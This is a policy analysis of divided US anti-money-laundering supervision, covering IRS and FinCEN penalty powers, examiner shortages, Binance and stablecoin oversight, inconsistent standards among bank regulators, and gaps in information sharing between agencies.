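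The same group of examiners also checks the cash reports of car dealers and other businesses, where the IRS can impose penalties itself. The IRS closed 3,507 of these cases in the same three years and imposed penalties in 49 percent of them, totaling $10.3 million. Most of the penalties were probably small, since 39 businesses in the auditors' sample owed a combined $25,600. Over the same period, FinCEN imposed no penalties for negligent BSA violations. A missing cash report is easier to prove than a weak AML program, which may explain some of the difference, and the audit does not show that the small fines improved reporting. But the comparison suggests that examiners use modest penalties when their agency can impose them.

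The auditors recommended that the IRS work with FinCEN on obtaining penalty authority, or else move its staff to more productive work. The IRS rejected this, saying that FinCEN intended to keep the power so that penalties would be consistent across agencies, and that the IRS could not change Treasury's regulation itself. It also disputed the auditors' estimate that the government had forgone $33.1 million in penalties. The auditors had multiplied the violations in their sample by $500 and scaled up the result. The IRS reasonably objected that this assumed every violation deserved a penalty and ignored the law's exception for firms with a good excuse. It accepted the other four recommendations.

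In this case, the division of supervision helped cause the gap. The IRS finds the violations but cannot impose fines, while FinCEN has that power but does not want minor cases. FinCEN's concern for consistency is fair, but no one was penalized for negligence in those years. The two agencies could have done better under the existing arrangement. FinCEN could have decided to penalize repeated negligence, and IRS examiners could have referred the 26 firms that repeated their violations. The program's weaknesses were not new. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Improve the Bank Secrecy Act Compliance Program* (2004) had called for more work on it fourteen years earlier.

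The arrangement is much the same today. Under the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act Examiner Responsibilities* (2026), the March 2026 version of the staff manual, the agency is still limited to examining, and its examiners still list violations in a letter and draw up recommendations for the firm to agree to. FinCEN does penalize firms in serious cases. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three penalties, two of them against types of business that the IRS examines: the MSB Brink's Global Services and a California card club. The third, against TD Bank, accounted for nearly all of the $1.3 billion total. Two penalties in a year pose little threat to more than 350,000 firms, most of which are far smaller than Brink's.

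### Too few examiners for the number of firms

At its 2016 pace, the IRS would need about fifty years to visit every firm now assigned to it, whereas federal bank examiners return every 12 to 18 months. This comparison exaggerates the problem because most of the IRS's firms are MSB agents, which often follow a program written by the larger company they represent. If the IRS examined only the 29,514 MSBs that Treasury counted as registered in their own right in December 2025, it could reach each one about every four years.

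Between 2014 and 2016, the IRS closed 8,313 examinations of the shops that act as money transmitters' agents and 204 of the transmitters themselves, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The split is approximate because the IRS sometimes reclassified a firm while closing its case, but most of the effort clearly went to shops. Examining a shop shows how one counter applies the rules, while examining the company's headquarters can test the monitoring system behind thousands of counters. More headquarters examinations might have improved coverage without more staff, although each one takes much longer.

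Staffing has probably become tighter since. The IRS shrank from 102,000 employees to fewer than 76,000 in the first half of 2025, as CFO Dive (2025) reported, and about 26 percent of revenue agents, who carry out its more complex tax audits, had left or planned to leave. These figures do not separate out the BSA program. If the program had kept its 2016 staff until 2025 and then shrunk at the same rate, it would now have about 215 people, or one for every 137 registered MSBs, not counting casinos, jewelers or the MSBs' agents.

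The shortage comes mainly from funding and priorities, which Congress and the IRS decide. Divided supervision makes it harder to correct because FinCEN cannot move IRS staff to the work. The IRS also has its own reason to value the visits, which produce leads for tax audits. Between 2014 and 2016, it closed 2,992 tax examinations that began with referrals from the BSA program and assessed $226 million. Some of the assessments may have had other causes, and taxpayers had fully paid only $77 million by the end of 2017. That return is much larger than the penalties, but it is little evidence of whether the firms' laundering controls improved. A unified supervisor would not be distracted by tax collection, but it would not necessarily have more money.

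FinCEN has started to use its database to decide where examiners should go. In December 2025 it announced an operation aimed at more than 100 money services businesses near the southwest border, based on a review of over a million currency transaction reports and 87,000 suspicious activity reports. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the operation led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the IRS for examination and more than 50 letters to firms about their compliance. This approach combines central analysis with the IRS's examiners, and is probably a better use of a small staff than examining firms on a fixed schedule. However, a firm that files no reports may not show up in the data.

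The examiners' other methods of finding such firms suit neighborhood businesses. The IRS manual tells examiners to look for signs advertising financial services, read neighborhood publications and ask every firm they examine about its local competitors. They might well find an unregistered check casher this way, but a crypto exchange may have no premises. Brink's was also harder to spot, because armored car companies have a limited exemption and Brink's had gone beyond it. It moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash across the southwest border for high-risk customers without registering as an MSB, and FinCEN fined it $37 million in early 2025.

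### Crypto exchanges and Binance

Crypto exchanges that count as money services businesses have been covered by a rule and subject to IRS examination since 2013, but the IRS did not include crypto firms in its annual plan until 2016. In 2017 it completed six of the 12 examinations it had planned. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS database held 115 crypto businesses in August 2017, of which 96 were waiting for selection and ten were under examination. The inspector general had recommended a year earlier that the IRS involve its Bank Secrecy Act staff in planning for virtual currency, but the IRS had not yet done so.

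Binance opened in July 2017 and soon became the world's largest crypto exchange. It had no fixed headquarters and served many American customers without registering with FinCEN. FinCEN's rules apply to foreign firms that do substantial business in the United States, so operating from abroad did not exempt Binance.

If an IRS examiner had taken an interest in Binance in 2018, they would usually have started by sending a letter explaining that the firm might have duties under the BSA. The examiner could then have asked for its records. If Binance had refused, the IRS could have issued a summons, but it would have needed a court to enforce it against a company whose staff and servers were largely abroad. Court enforcement works better against a domestic firm. In 2017 the IRS won a case that required Coinbase, an exchange based in San Francisco, to hand over information on customers with more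 than $20,000 in annual transactions, although the IRS was using its tax powers. Even with Binance's records, the examiner could only have written another letter and referred the case to FinCEN or to criminal investigators. The IRS had no license to revoke and no power to order Binance to stop serving Americans.

A joint case by agencies with stronger powers changed Binance's conduct. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including failing to register and failing to maintain an effective AML program, and agreed to pay the government more than $4.3 billion. FinCEN's share was a $3.4 billion penalty. According to FinCEN, Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. Binance also had to leave the US market completely, review its past transactions and accept an outside monitor for five years. A bank regulator can order measures like these on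 its own authority, but FinCEN obtained them through a settlement, more than six years after the exchange opened.

A single supervisor probably would not have acted much sooner. Binance had little in the country for any American agency to inspect or seize, and it probably settled because of the threat of prosecution. The IRS did contribute to the criminal case, but through IRS Criminal Investigation rather than its BSA examiners. Having several agencies may even have helped, since the CFTC had sued Binance in March 2023 under the futures trading laws it enforces. Divided supervision mattered more for the crypto firms within reach of American agencies. A supervisor with technical staff and the power to issue orders could have examined most of the 115 businesses in the IRS database within a year or two.

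### Stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act

Congress took a different approach to stablecoins, which are digital tokens backed by reserves and designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Before 2025, non-bank issuers were generally money transmitters under the BSA, with the IRS responsible for federal examinations and the states for licensing. The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, makes licensed issuers a separate category of financial institution under the BSA and gives each one a supervisor when it is licensed. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

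If an issuer is a subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union, the parent's federal regulator supervises it. The OCC supervises non-bank companies with a federal license. A company with no more than $10 billion of coins in circulation may choose a state license instead, if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. If it grows beyond that limit, it must normally either come under federal supervision alongside the state's or stop issuing new coins until it falls below the limit again.

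This closes the gap that the 2018 audit exposed for federally supervised issuers. The OCC can examine a non-bank issuer, order it to correct a fault and fine it without waiting for FinCEN. Congress gave this work to agencies that already had examiners and the power to issue orders, rather than to a single new supervisor.

Smaller issuers with state licenses face weaker federal oversight. The state supervises them, and a federal regulator can normally take enforcement action only in unusual and exigent circumstances. The act also requires Treasury to write BSA rules for issuers. Unless those rules assign the federal examination to another agency, the residual clause in FinCEN's delegation would give it to the IRS. The IRS could then be responsible for examining state-licensed issuers with as much as $9 billion in circulation, as well as small check cashers.

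The act also does not change who examines the exchanges where most people buy and sell the coins. The IRS still examines exchanges that are MSBs, and it can only send them a letter, even if the OCC can order the issuer of a coin they sell to improve its controls.

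## Different standards from different examiners

How strict a firm's examination is may depend on which agency conducts it. This inconsistency can take several forms. The written rules may differ, so that one firm has a duty that another lacks. Two agencies may enforce the same rule by different methods, with one examiner reading the firm's policies and another also checking a sample of its transactions. Or the agencies may respond differently to the same fault, one with a private request to improve and the other with a public order.

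The written rules for banks barely differ. According to the *Interagency Statement on Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Requirements*, which five bank and credit union regulators issued together in July 2007, each agency's AML program rule imposes "substantially the same requirements". To keep the rules aligned, each agency has to amend its own, and in 2026 the Federal Reserve worked to a separate timetable from the others.

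The rules differ more between types of firm, such as banks and insurers, but Congress and Treasury set those rules, and a single national examiner would have to apply them too. The complaint about divided examination is therefore mainly about methods and consequences.

### Bank examinations before 2005

The most detailed comparison of methods is a report that GAO sent to the Senate Banking Committee in April 2006. GAO staff read the files of 138 examinations from January 2000 to June 2004 in which examiners had found at least one BSA violation. Thirty files came from each of the OCC, the FDIC, the NCUA and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which then supervised savings associations, and 18 came from the Federal Reserve. The sample was too small to represent each agency's work, and GAO did not interview the examiners involved or judge whether their findings were correct. Unlike the other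 agencies' files, the Federal Reserve's all concerned banks already under a formal enforcement action.

The agencies followed the same broad steps. Examiners drew up a risk profile of the bank, used it to decide how much to review, and discussed their findings with the bank's management. They differed mainly in transaction testing, in which an examiner checks a sample of wire transfers, cash deposits or reports to see whether the bank's controls worked. The Federal Reserve required some testing in every examination. The OCC required it at large banks but left it to the examiner's judgment at smaller ones, and the FDIC, OTS and NCUA also relied on judgment. A small bank with well-written policies could therefore pass without anyone checking whether its staff followed them.

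Examiners also used different lists of factors to judge a bank's independent audit. This affected the rest of the examination, because an examiner who trusted the audit might do less testing.

The agencies' vocabulary differed even more. A "violation" generally meant that the bank had broken the BSA or its regulations, while a "deficiency" meant that its program was faulty but not unlawful. But examiners disagreed about how to tell the two apart, and they also used the terms "weaknesses", "exceptions" and "apparent violations". The Federal Reserve gave its examiners no written guidance on the distinction, the FDIC gave examples, and the NCUA did not recognize it. If a bank had a sound practice but had never written it down, the NCUA would record a violation, whereas an official at the Federal Reserve told GAO that examiners there would ask for a written policy without citing a violation.

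GAO found at least eight instances, involving 17 institutions, in which examiners labeled apparently similar problems differently. One bank had not tested its controls at all 15 branches every year and had missed a scheduled audit. Federal Reserve examiners called this a deficiency, but OTS and FDIC examiners cited other institutions for violations when they failed to carry out independent testing. Eight instances in 138 files is not many, but GAO could only count cases where the files happened to contain comparable problems.

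Figures FinCEN compiled for fiscal 2005 suggest how much the labels mattered. The table shows rates calculated from the totals in GAO's report. Of the 2,119 enforcement actions, 2,048 were informal, such as a signed commitment to fix a problem.

| Agency | BSA examinations | Violations per 100 examinations | Enforcement actions per 100 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | 2,525 | 102 | 7 |
| NCUA | 4,715 | 101 | 39 |
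| OTS | 722 | 71 | 4 |
| OCC | 1,530 | 26 | 3 |
| Federal Reserve | 680 | 14 | 8 |

FDIC examiners cited violations about seven times as often as Federal Reserve examiners, yet the two agencies took enforcement action at nearly the same rate. If banks under the FDIC had been seven times worse, one would expect many more actions against them. Much of the gap in violations probably comes from how each agency defined and counted them. The NCUA's high rate of enforcement actions may have a similar explanation, because it recorded even modest problems in a written agreement with the credit union. The agencies also supervised different kinds of institution, so the table cannot show which of them was strictest. It does show that a total of violations across the agencies would combine different things.

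### The joint manual and its limits

On June 30, 2005, before GAO had finished its work, the five agencies issued a joint examination manual through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which sets common standards for federal bank examiners. FinCEN helped write it. The manual was meant to have every examiner follow the same steps from the initial risk assessment to the final conclusions. It included a common list of questions about the independent audit, such as whether the auditor was independent and whether anyone had followed up on earlier faults. It also required transaction testing in every examination, however low the bank's risk. The agencies then trained federal and state examiners across the country and rewrote the forms examiners used to record their work.

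The manual addressed the differences in method fairly directly, at least on paper. All the examinations in GAO's sample predated it, so GAO could say only that greater consistency was likely. The manual did not standardize the terms regulators used for BSA problems, and GAO recommended that the agencies and FinCEN study whether a uniform classification was feasible, which they supported. In an earlier information-sharing agreement, they had avoided the issue by having the regulators report all "significant" problems to FinCEN, whatever each regulator called them.

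The agencies have revised the manual several times since. In April 2020 they rewrote its central chapters to put more weight on fitting each examination to the bank's risks. They also separated legal requirements more clearly from suggestions, to stop examiners from treating suggestions as obligations, which would hold banks to a stricter standard than the law does. And they told examiners that minor weaknesses and technical violations alone do not make a program inadequate. But fitting examinations to each bank also gives examiners more discretion, which partly undermines the uniformity that the 2005 edition was supposed to bring.

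The bank manual does not govern examinations of MSBs or casinos. FinCEN and the IRS published a separate manual for MSBs in 2008, and IRS examiners also follow their agency's staff manual. The November 2006 version of that staff manual described a narrower examination than the bank manual did. The examiner began with the firm's most recent six months and could close the case if the first three months showed a sound program and no serious problems. Before widening the search, the examiner had to weigh the likely benefit against the staff time.

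Some of the differences reflect the kinds of firms being examined. IRS examiners compared the number of cash reports a casino had filed with its gambling revenue, and looked for large swings in a currency exchanger's end-of-day cash. Neither check would make much sense at an ordinary bank. When examining an agent of a large money transmitter, IRS examiners could ask the transmitter which of its agents handled the most business. But a six-month review window is a bigger limitation for the IRS, which returns far less often than bank regulators do. If an MSB saw an examiner every four years, a six-month review would leave three and a half years of activity unexamined.

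### When an agency must issue an order

Differences in how agencies respond to violations matter more to firms than differences in the terms they use. In the early 2000s, the agencies differed in how they interpreted their legal duty to issue a cease-and-desist order over an inadequate AML program or an uncorrected problem. An FDIC representative told GAO that the agency might not automatically take formal action over one faulty part of a program if the bank had a good record and wanted to cooperate. The Federal Reserve usually issued an order but sometimes accepted a written agreement. The OCC rewrote its guidance in November 2004 to make clear that an order was mandatory, after its own reviewers found that staff had treated violations inconsistently.

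That last example suggests that inconsistency does not come only from having several agencies, since staff within the OCC reached different results when applying the agency's own rule. In 2005, after the failures at Riggs Bank, another internal review concluded that the OCC should have taken stronger action at eight of the 24 community banks sampled. The OCC responded by having a senior official at headquarters make the final decision on every citation of the AML program rule.

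The joint statement of July 2007 set out a common reading of the duty. It was intended to make the agencies' enforcement decisions more consistent, according to the Federal Reserve (2007). FinCEN's director, James Freis, called it "another positive step with respect to clarity and consistency" (FinCEN, 2007).

Under the statement, an agency issues an order if a bank has no written program covering all the required parts, or has one but does not carry it out. It also issues an order if defects in one or more parts make the program ineffective, for example because the bank has also systematically failed to file reports or insiders are deeply involved in wrongdoing. A bank with good training, testing and a compliance officer would still receive an order if its controls failed in a high-risk business that affected its overall compliance. A bank whose only fault was poor training would normally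 face criticism instead, unless the training was bad enough to make the whole program ineffective.

The rule on uncorrected problems is narrower than the statute's wording suggests. The problem must normally be a serious defect that examiners have described in writing as one the board or senior management must correct. The problem found at the later examination must also be substantially the same. If examiners criticize out-of-date training, and the next examination finds that the bank has fixed the training but has weak internal controls, the agency can choose how to respond. It also need not act if the repair takes longer than one examination cycle, as replacing a computer system often does, provided the bank has made substantial progress.

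These examples leave less room for disagreement, but officials still have to decide whether a program is effective as a whole. According to its notes, the statement is general guidance that neither requires nor rules out action in a particular case. It also does not cover money penalties. Two agencies could therefore follow it in good faith and still treat similar banks differently.

The agencies replaced it in August 2020 to promote "a consistent approach", according to the Federal Reserve's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Requirements*. The new version states that isolated or technical violations generally do not lead to an order, and explains how the agencies judge faults in a single part of the program (NCUA, 2020). The OCC (2020) told its banks that the statement created no new standards.

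FinCEN did not sign the joint statement and published its own list of factors instead. Money Laundering News' *Regulators Provide Greater Transparency into BSA/AML Enforcement Process* (2020) describes these factors, which include how serious and widespread the violations were, whether the firm cooperated and whether it had broken the rules before. The bank agencies' guidance does not bind FinCEN, as lawyers pointed out in Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Explain Policy on BSA/AML Cease and Desist Orders*. A bank might persuade its regulator that no order was necessary and still face a FinCEN penalty for the same conduct.

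### The same bank under two examiners

If FDIC examiners cite more violations than OCC examiners, GAO's comparison can't show whether the examiners are stricter or the banks they examine commit more violations. Banks choose their charters, so a cautious bank might prefer one supervisor and a risky bank another.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares state and federal examiners using banks that both examine in turn. Since the mid-1990s, many state-chartered banks have alternated between state and federal examinations, 12 or 18 months apart. A 1994 law encouraged this arrangement to spare banks from two examinations in the same year. Because the turns follow a set schedule, federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive when a bank is in trouble, so any systematic difference in results comes from the examiners.

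The study covers the years 1996 to 2010 and uses CAMELS, the confidential rating that each examination produces. The rating is named after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. It measures a bank's general health, and the study contains no separate data on money-laundering controls, so it does not show that state examiners are softer on those.

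In simplified form, the researchers estimated this equation:

rating of bank *i* in quarter *t* = *aᵢ* + *qₜ* + *b* × *Fᵢₜ* + error

Here *aᵢ* is the bank's usual rating, *qₜ* is the effect of anything that affected all banks in that quarter, and *Fᵢₜ* is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if a state did. The number of interest is *b*, the change in rating from having a federal examiner.

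Federal examiners gave worse ratings than state examiners, by about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. They also made 62 percent of the downgrades. The gap was wider at banks supervised by the Federal Reserve, which made 73 percent of the downgrades there, than at banks supervised by the FDIC, which made 60 percent. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

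Ratings seldom change, so these proportions can make the effect sound larger than it is. When the first examination was federal, it worsened a bank's rating by 0.07 points on average, and the state examination that followed reversed about 0.05 points of that. But the pattern held for all six parts of the rating and was strongest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

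A stricter rating is not necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that the state examiners were too lenient and found several. Bank failures were more common in states where the gap was wide. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40 percent higher chance of later falling into severe distress (a rating of 4 or 5). They found no sign that banks lent less under federal examiners. These results are consistent with leniency delaying repairs, but the states were not assigned their examiners at random, and other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. The abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* is more careful than the 2013 draft, and says only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

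The researchers also tested why the states were softer, and found that concern for the local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap grew by about half, perhaps because state officials wanted to protect local jobs and lending in a downturn. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. Examiners in the lenient states were less likely to move into finance, and the researchers found no support for the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

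It is uncertain how far this applies to anti-money-laundering (AML) supervision. Judging whether an AML program is adequate takes the same kind of discretion as judging management, so examiners may well differ there too. But an order to hire a compliance officer threatens a town's economy less than an order to raise capital, so the main motive for leniency might be weaker. The study also excludes banks in serious trouble, since only those rated 1 or 2 can alternate. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* noted that the study leaves out national banks because only the OCC examines them. In a wider sample that did include national banks, the OCC's ratings were not reliably different from the states' once the researchers controlled for differences between banks.

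There is some direct evidence about money laundering, but it concerns whether states checked BSA compliance at all. GAO reported that the FDIC's inspector general reviewed 72 state examination reports in March 2004 and found that 45 did not specifically address it. Some state departments thought the BSA was a federal matter, and many had tight budgets. Where state and federal examiners took turns, a bank whose state examiners skipped the BSA could go through a whole cycle without a BSA review. The FDIC responded by sending its own examiners to check BSA compliance whenever the state did not, and by November 2005, 45 state departments were doing the reviews themselves.

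### Choosing a supervisor

If supervisors differ and a bank can choose between them, the bank may pick the easier one. Supervisors may also relax their standards to keep the banks they supervise, especially if those banks pay them fees. Economists call this a race to the bottom.

Banks do switch supervisors. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to OTS supervision in 2007. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the official inquiry into the financial crisis linked the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of one of its riskier mortgages. But Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995 and its successor returned to a national one in 2004, which does not look like a steady search for the weakest supervisor. A bank with branches in many states may prefer to deal with one agency. Agarwal and colleagues did find that more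 new banks set up in states with relatively lenient examiners, and that state examiners were gentler with larger banks, which pay more in fees but are also harder to understand and employ more people.

The best-known case involving money laundering is that of Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, one of Japan's largest banks. It paid New York's Department of Financial Services $250 million in 2013 over transactions involving countries under US sanctions, and another $315 million in 2014 for pressing its consultants to soften a report on those transactions. In November 2017, while the department was again looking into its compliance, the bank got the OCC's approval to exchange its New York license for a federal one.

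The department accused the bank of trying to escape its investigation and claimed that it could still pursue conduct from the years when it supervised the bank. The bank said it wanted to bring its American business under one federal regulator, since the OCC already supervised its large subsidiary in California. It sued in federal court to stop the department from exercising authority over the branch.

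In February 2019 the OCC issued a cease-and-desist order requiring the bank, by then renamed MUFG Bank, to correct failures in the AML programs of its branches in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. That June the bank paid the state $33 million to settle the dispute and kept its federal license.

The bank remained under supervision after the switch, and its new regulator found fault with its AML program within about 15 months. But the switch did replace an agency that had twice imposed very large penalties with one that started by requiring corrections. The final $33 million the state collected was far less than it had collected before, but it was for different conduct, and nobody knows what the state would have found if it had finished its inquiry. The bank's explanation and the department's accusation could both be true.

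Few other firms have this choice. A money transmitter can move its headquarters, but its federal examiner is still the IRS. Congress could also limit switching without merging any agencies, for instance by barring a change of license while an investigation is open or by giving the old supervisor clear authority to finish its case.

### Why the agencies resisted a single standard

Bank regulators defended some of the differences GAO had found. An OCC official said that no two institutions were alike and that the AML program rule was never meant to be "one size fits all". NCUA officials thought flexibility was more important than a common vocabulary because the institutions differed so much. A rural credit union that knows most of its members does not need the same controls as a bank that moves money for foreign banks, and an examiner who spends a day at the credit union and months at the bank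 is responding sensibly to risk.

A uniform standard can also be wrong for every bank at once. In 2003 Treasury's inspector general found that the OTS had relied on persuasion and managers' promises, which failed to get 21 of 68 sampled savings associations to correct their violations. Some of the violations continued for years. If a single national supervisor had worked this way, it could have failed at every bank, and there would have been no stricter agency to compare it with. Agarwal and colleagues could measure the leniency of state examiners only because federal examiners visited the same banks.

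This is a good argument for letting examiners vary how closely they look. It is a weaker defense of different labels, because differences in risk do not explain why one agency treats an unwritten but sound practice as a violation and another does not. Federal Reserve officials replied that labels for minor faults matter little so long as agencies are consistent about violations, which have more immediate consequences. But the examiners GAO interviewed disagreed about when a fault became a violation. Agencies can settle that question together and still send different examiners, as they showed by writing the 2005 manual and the 2007 statement. But those documents came 19 and 21 years after Congress first told the agencies to require AML procedures at banks.

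## What the agencies did not tell one another

Agencies can apply the same standard and still fail if they do not share what they know. FinCEN learns of most failures from other agencies' examiners, so it can rarely fine a bank unless those examiners report what they found. Examiners can plan their visits better if they can search the reports that firms have filed with FinCEN. IRS examiners need FinCEN's decision on the cases they refer for penalties. Federal agencies also need to know what state examiners have found at the banks and money transmitters that both inspect.

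A single federal supervisor could share most of this information internally, though not what the states hold. Some of it might still get lost. GAO found, in the bank regulators' internal quality reviews from 2005 to 2008, that staff at one agency had not reported some BSA violations to their own headquarters.

### What FinCEN learned about banks

Treasury guidance from 1990 described the kinds of violation that bank regulators should refer for possible further action, but the regulators referred few. From 2001 to 2004 the FDIC sent FinCEN 34 cases, the Federal Reserve eight, the OCC two, and the OTS and the NCUA one each, according to GAO's 2006 report on bank examinations. The regulators often told FinCEN about a case only shortly before they took their own formal action. FinCEN then sometimes penalized a bank long after the bank had fixed the problem.

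The OCC's low count seems unlikely to mean that the agency found few serious violations, because its own 2005 review found that it had been too lenient with some banks.

In 2004 Riggs Bank and AmSouth Bank paid large penalties for failing to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. Congressional committees were then asking why regulators took so long to act in such cases. OCC officials later told GAO that they had waited more than a year to penalize Riggs in coordination with FinCEN.

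On September 30, 2004, FinCEN signed an information-sharing agreement with the five bank and credit union regulators. The *Memorandum of Understanding* covered any "significant BSA violation or deficiency", which meant a pervasive fault in a bank's AML program, reports or records, or a failure to respond to earlier warnings. A single serious violation also counted if the bank had acted willfully or recklessly, or had created a substantial risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. The table shows the main information each regulator had to send FinCEN.

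| Information | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of a significant violation | 30 days after citing the bank in writing |
| Relevant parts of the examination report | 30 days after completing it |
| Notice of a public enforcement action | 30 days after deciding on it, and always before announcing it |
| Notice of a non-public enforcement action | 30 days after taking it |
| Examiners' working papers, if FinCEN asks for them | 45 days after the request |
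| Totals of examinations, violations and enforcement actions | 45 days after the end of each quarter |
| Description of the examination program, its staff and training | October 1 each year |

In return, FinCEN had to send the regulators a quarterly summary of their figures and tell each regulator which of its banks FinCEN was considering penalizing. It also had to notify a bank's regulator before taking action against the bank.

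Suppose OCC examiners found that a bank had failed to report suspicious wire transfers for years. Before the agreement, FinCEN might have heard about the failure just before the OCC announced an order, or not at all. Under the agreement, FinCEN would receive a notice within a month of the written citation, followed by the relevant pages of the examination report. The OCC would also tell FinCEN if the bank later missed the deadlines in an order.

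FinCEN could also compare the regulators' work for the first time. Its early summaries showed that violations of the rules on customer identification, independent testing and training were rising, but the totals did not show why, and the regulators still used different terms for similar faults. Some regulators told GAO in 2009 that the summaries were of little use because they only repeated figures the regulators had supplied.

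The number of cases reaching FinCEN rose from about a dozen a year between 2001 and 2004 to more than 200 a year between 2006 and 2008. The increase overstates the agreement's effect, because the later figures include cases from the SEC and the IRS, and because the agreement required notice of violations that might not have led to a referral before. The penalties are better evidence. FinCEN acted alone in all six of its bank penalties from 2000 to 2003, but acted with a regulator in all five from 2004 and 2005. One of those five, the Riggs penalty, came before the agreement, so the agencies had already begun to cooperate more closely.

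One weakness of the agreement was that the 30 days began only when the regulator cited the bank in writing, which could be months after an examiner noticed the problem. In 2026, FinCEN proposed that it receive 30 days' notice before certain actions, which would involve it earlier.

Divided supervision caused the original problem, but FinCEN could have dealt with it sooner by using its existing power to demand periodic reports.

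FinCEN also had to negotiate separately with each of the other agencies. It signed agreements with the IRS in April 2005, the SEC in December 2006 and the CFTC in January 2009. The CFTC had first approached FinCEN in the fall of 2004, more than four years before they signed, and both agencies contributed to the delay. In the meantime, FinCEN did not receive the examination procedures for futures firms, which a single supervisor could have obtained sooner from its own examiners, and the CFTC did not compile statistics on those examinations.

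### Two systems for the same reports

In the mid-2000s the IRS collected and stored BSA reports, while FinCEN controlled law enforcement's access to them. FinCEN tried to build its own system, BSA Direct, for searching and sharing the reports, but abandoned it in 2006 after spending $14 million.

GAO reviewed the failure of BSA Direct that December. Route Fifty's *FinCEN, IRS must better manage data* reported GAO's finding that FinCEN had managed the project poorly and had started to invest before it had a long-term plan for the data. FinCEN had also failed to coordinate with the IRS, which had built a system, WebCBRS, with many of the same capabilities. FinCEN moved to WebCBRS when BSA Direct failed.

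The division helps explain why two parts of the Treasury were paying for similar systems. It does not explain why BSA Direct failed, since any agency can mismanage a computer project. The failure also caused delay, and FinCEN's later search tool, FinCEN Query, did not open until the fall of 2012, according to GAO.

GAO's 2006 review also found that the IRS had trouble identifying the firms it was supposed to examine, partly because FinCEN's regulations were confusing about which firms they covered. In 2005 the IRS database listed about 107,000 possible non-bank financial firms, but FinCEN estimated that there could be 200,000 money services businesses alone.

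To help the IRS find unregistered MSBs, FinCEN searched banks' SARs for mentions of them and sent the IRS a list of 100 to 300 possible names three or four times a year. By June 2008 the IRS database had more than 200,000 MSB locations, but IRS officials told GAO that only about 20 percent of the new ones came from FinCEN and the states; the IRS had found most of them itself.

### IRS referrals that waited for a decision

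GAO's February 2009 audit, requested by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how all the agencies worked together. GAO staff spent 16 months reading laws, agreements and examination procedures. They interviewed FinCEN, the federal examining agencies, selected state regulators, industry associations, 20 banks and credit unions, eight securities firms and two futures firms. They then compared the agencies' conduct with good practices for cooperation that GAO had published in 2005. This method could show where agencies did not share information, but not how much money laundering went unnoticed as a result.

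Some of the longest delays were in IRS referrals. An IRS examiner who wanted FinCEN to consider a penalty needed a manager's support, and then an IRS analyst decided whether to forward the case. FinCEN's Office of Compliance then assessed the case and could close it, send the firm a letter or present it to a committee, which decided whether the Office of Enforcement should investigate. FinCEN officials estimated that about 6 percent of referrals from all agencies reached that stage.

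The table shows how long FinCEN took on average. The figures cover cases from all agencies and from firms that reported themselves.

| Fiscal year | Cases received | Days in Compliance | Days in Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 268 | 198 | 349 |
| 2007 | 241 | 275 | 433 |
| 2008 | 275 | 208 | 277 |

Part of the improvement in 2008 came from FinCEN no longer counting days when a case was on hold. Without that change, the average in Compliance would have been 235 days.

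A case that took the average time in both offices in 2008 would have lasted about 16 months. The IRS normally revisited a firm within 12 months of sending a violation letter, but it did not return while a case was open because it did not want to interfere with a possible FinCEN penalty. A firm with violations serious enough to refer could therefore wait longer for its next visit than a firm with minor ones.

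IRS officials blamed the delays on FinCEN, which they thought was too slow. FinCEN officials replied that IRS referrals often lacked documents, and that law enforcement sometimes asked them to hold a case during a criminal investigation. The number of referrals probably did not cause the delays, since the IRS sent only about 50 in three years. By comparison, it sent violation letters to 5,768 firms in fiscal 2008 alone.

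In May 2010 the agencies adopted a plan that set time limits for decisions and required staff to discuss pending cases regularly. The delays continued, and the inspector general's 2018 audit found that most of the referrals the IRS forwarded from 2014 to 2016 were still undecided at the end of 2017.

A single supervisor would also need time to investigate a serious case, but its examiners could keep visiting the firm, and it could order corrections before deciding on a fine. Dividing supervision between the IRS and FinCEN caused the long gap between visits, though the two agencies could have agreed that examiners would return while a referral was pending.

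### What the IRS and the states did not exchange

FinCEN used a standard agreement to obtain findings from state regulators. According to FinCEN's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network Signs Information Sharing Agreements with State Banking Agencies*, the agreements began with New York in April 2005 and soon covered more than half of the state banking agencies. By October 2008, 46 state agencies had signed.

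The template, FinCEN's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2005), largely copied the agreement with the bank regulators, including the 30-day deadline for reporting significant violations. Some of its terms were looser for the states, which had to report the number of violations only if they had the figures and had to use only their "best efforts" to report firms that ignored an order. Either side could leave on 30 days' notice.

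The IRS had its own agreements with 43 state agencies, mainly about MSBs. Each quarter, a state was supposed to send the IRS a list of its licensed MSBs, its examination reports and its schedule of coming examinations. The IRS was supposed to send back its violation letters, a list of MSBs in the state and its own schedule.

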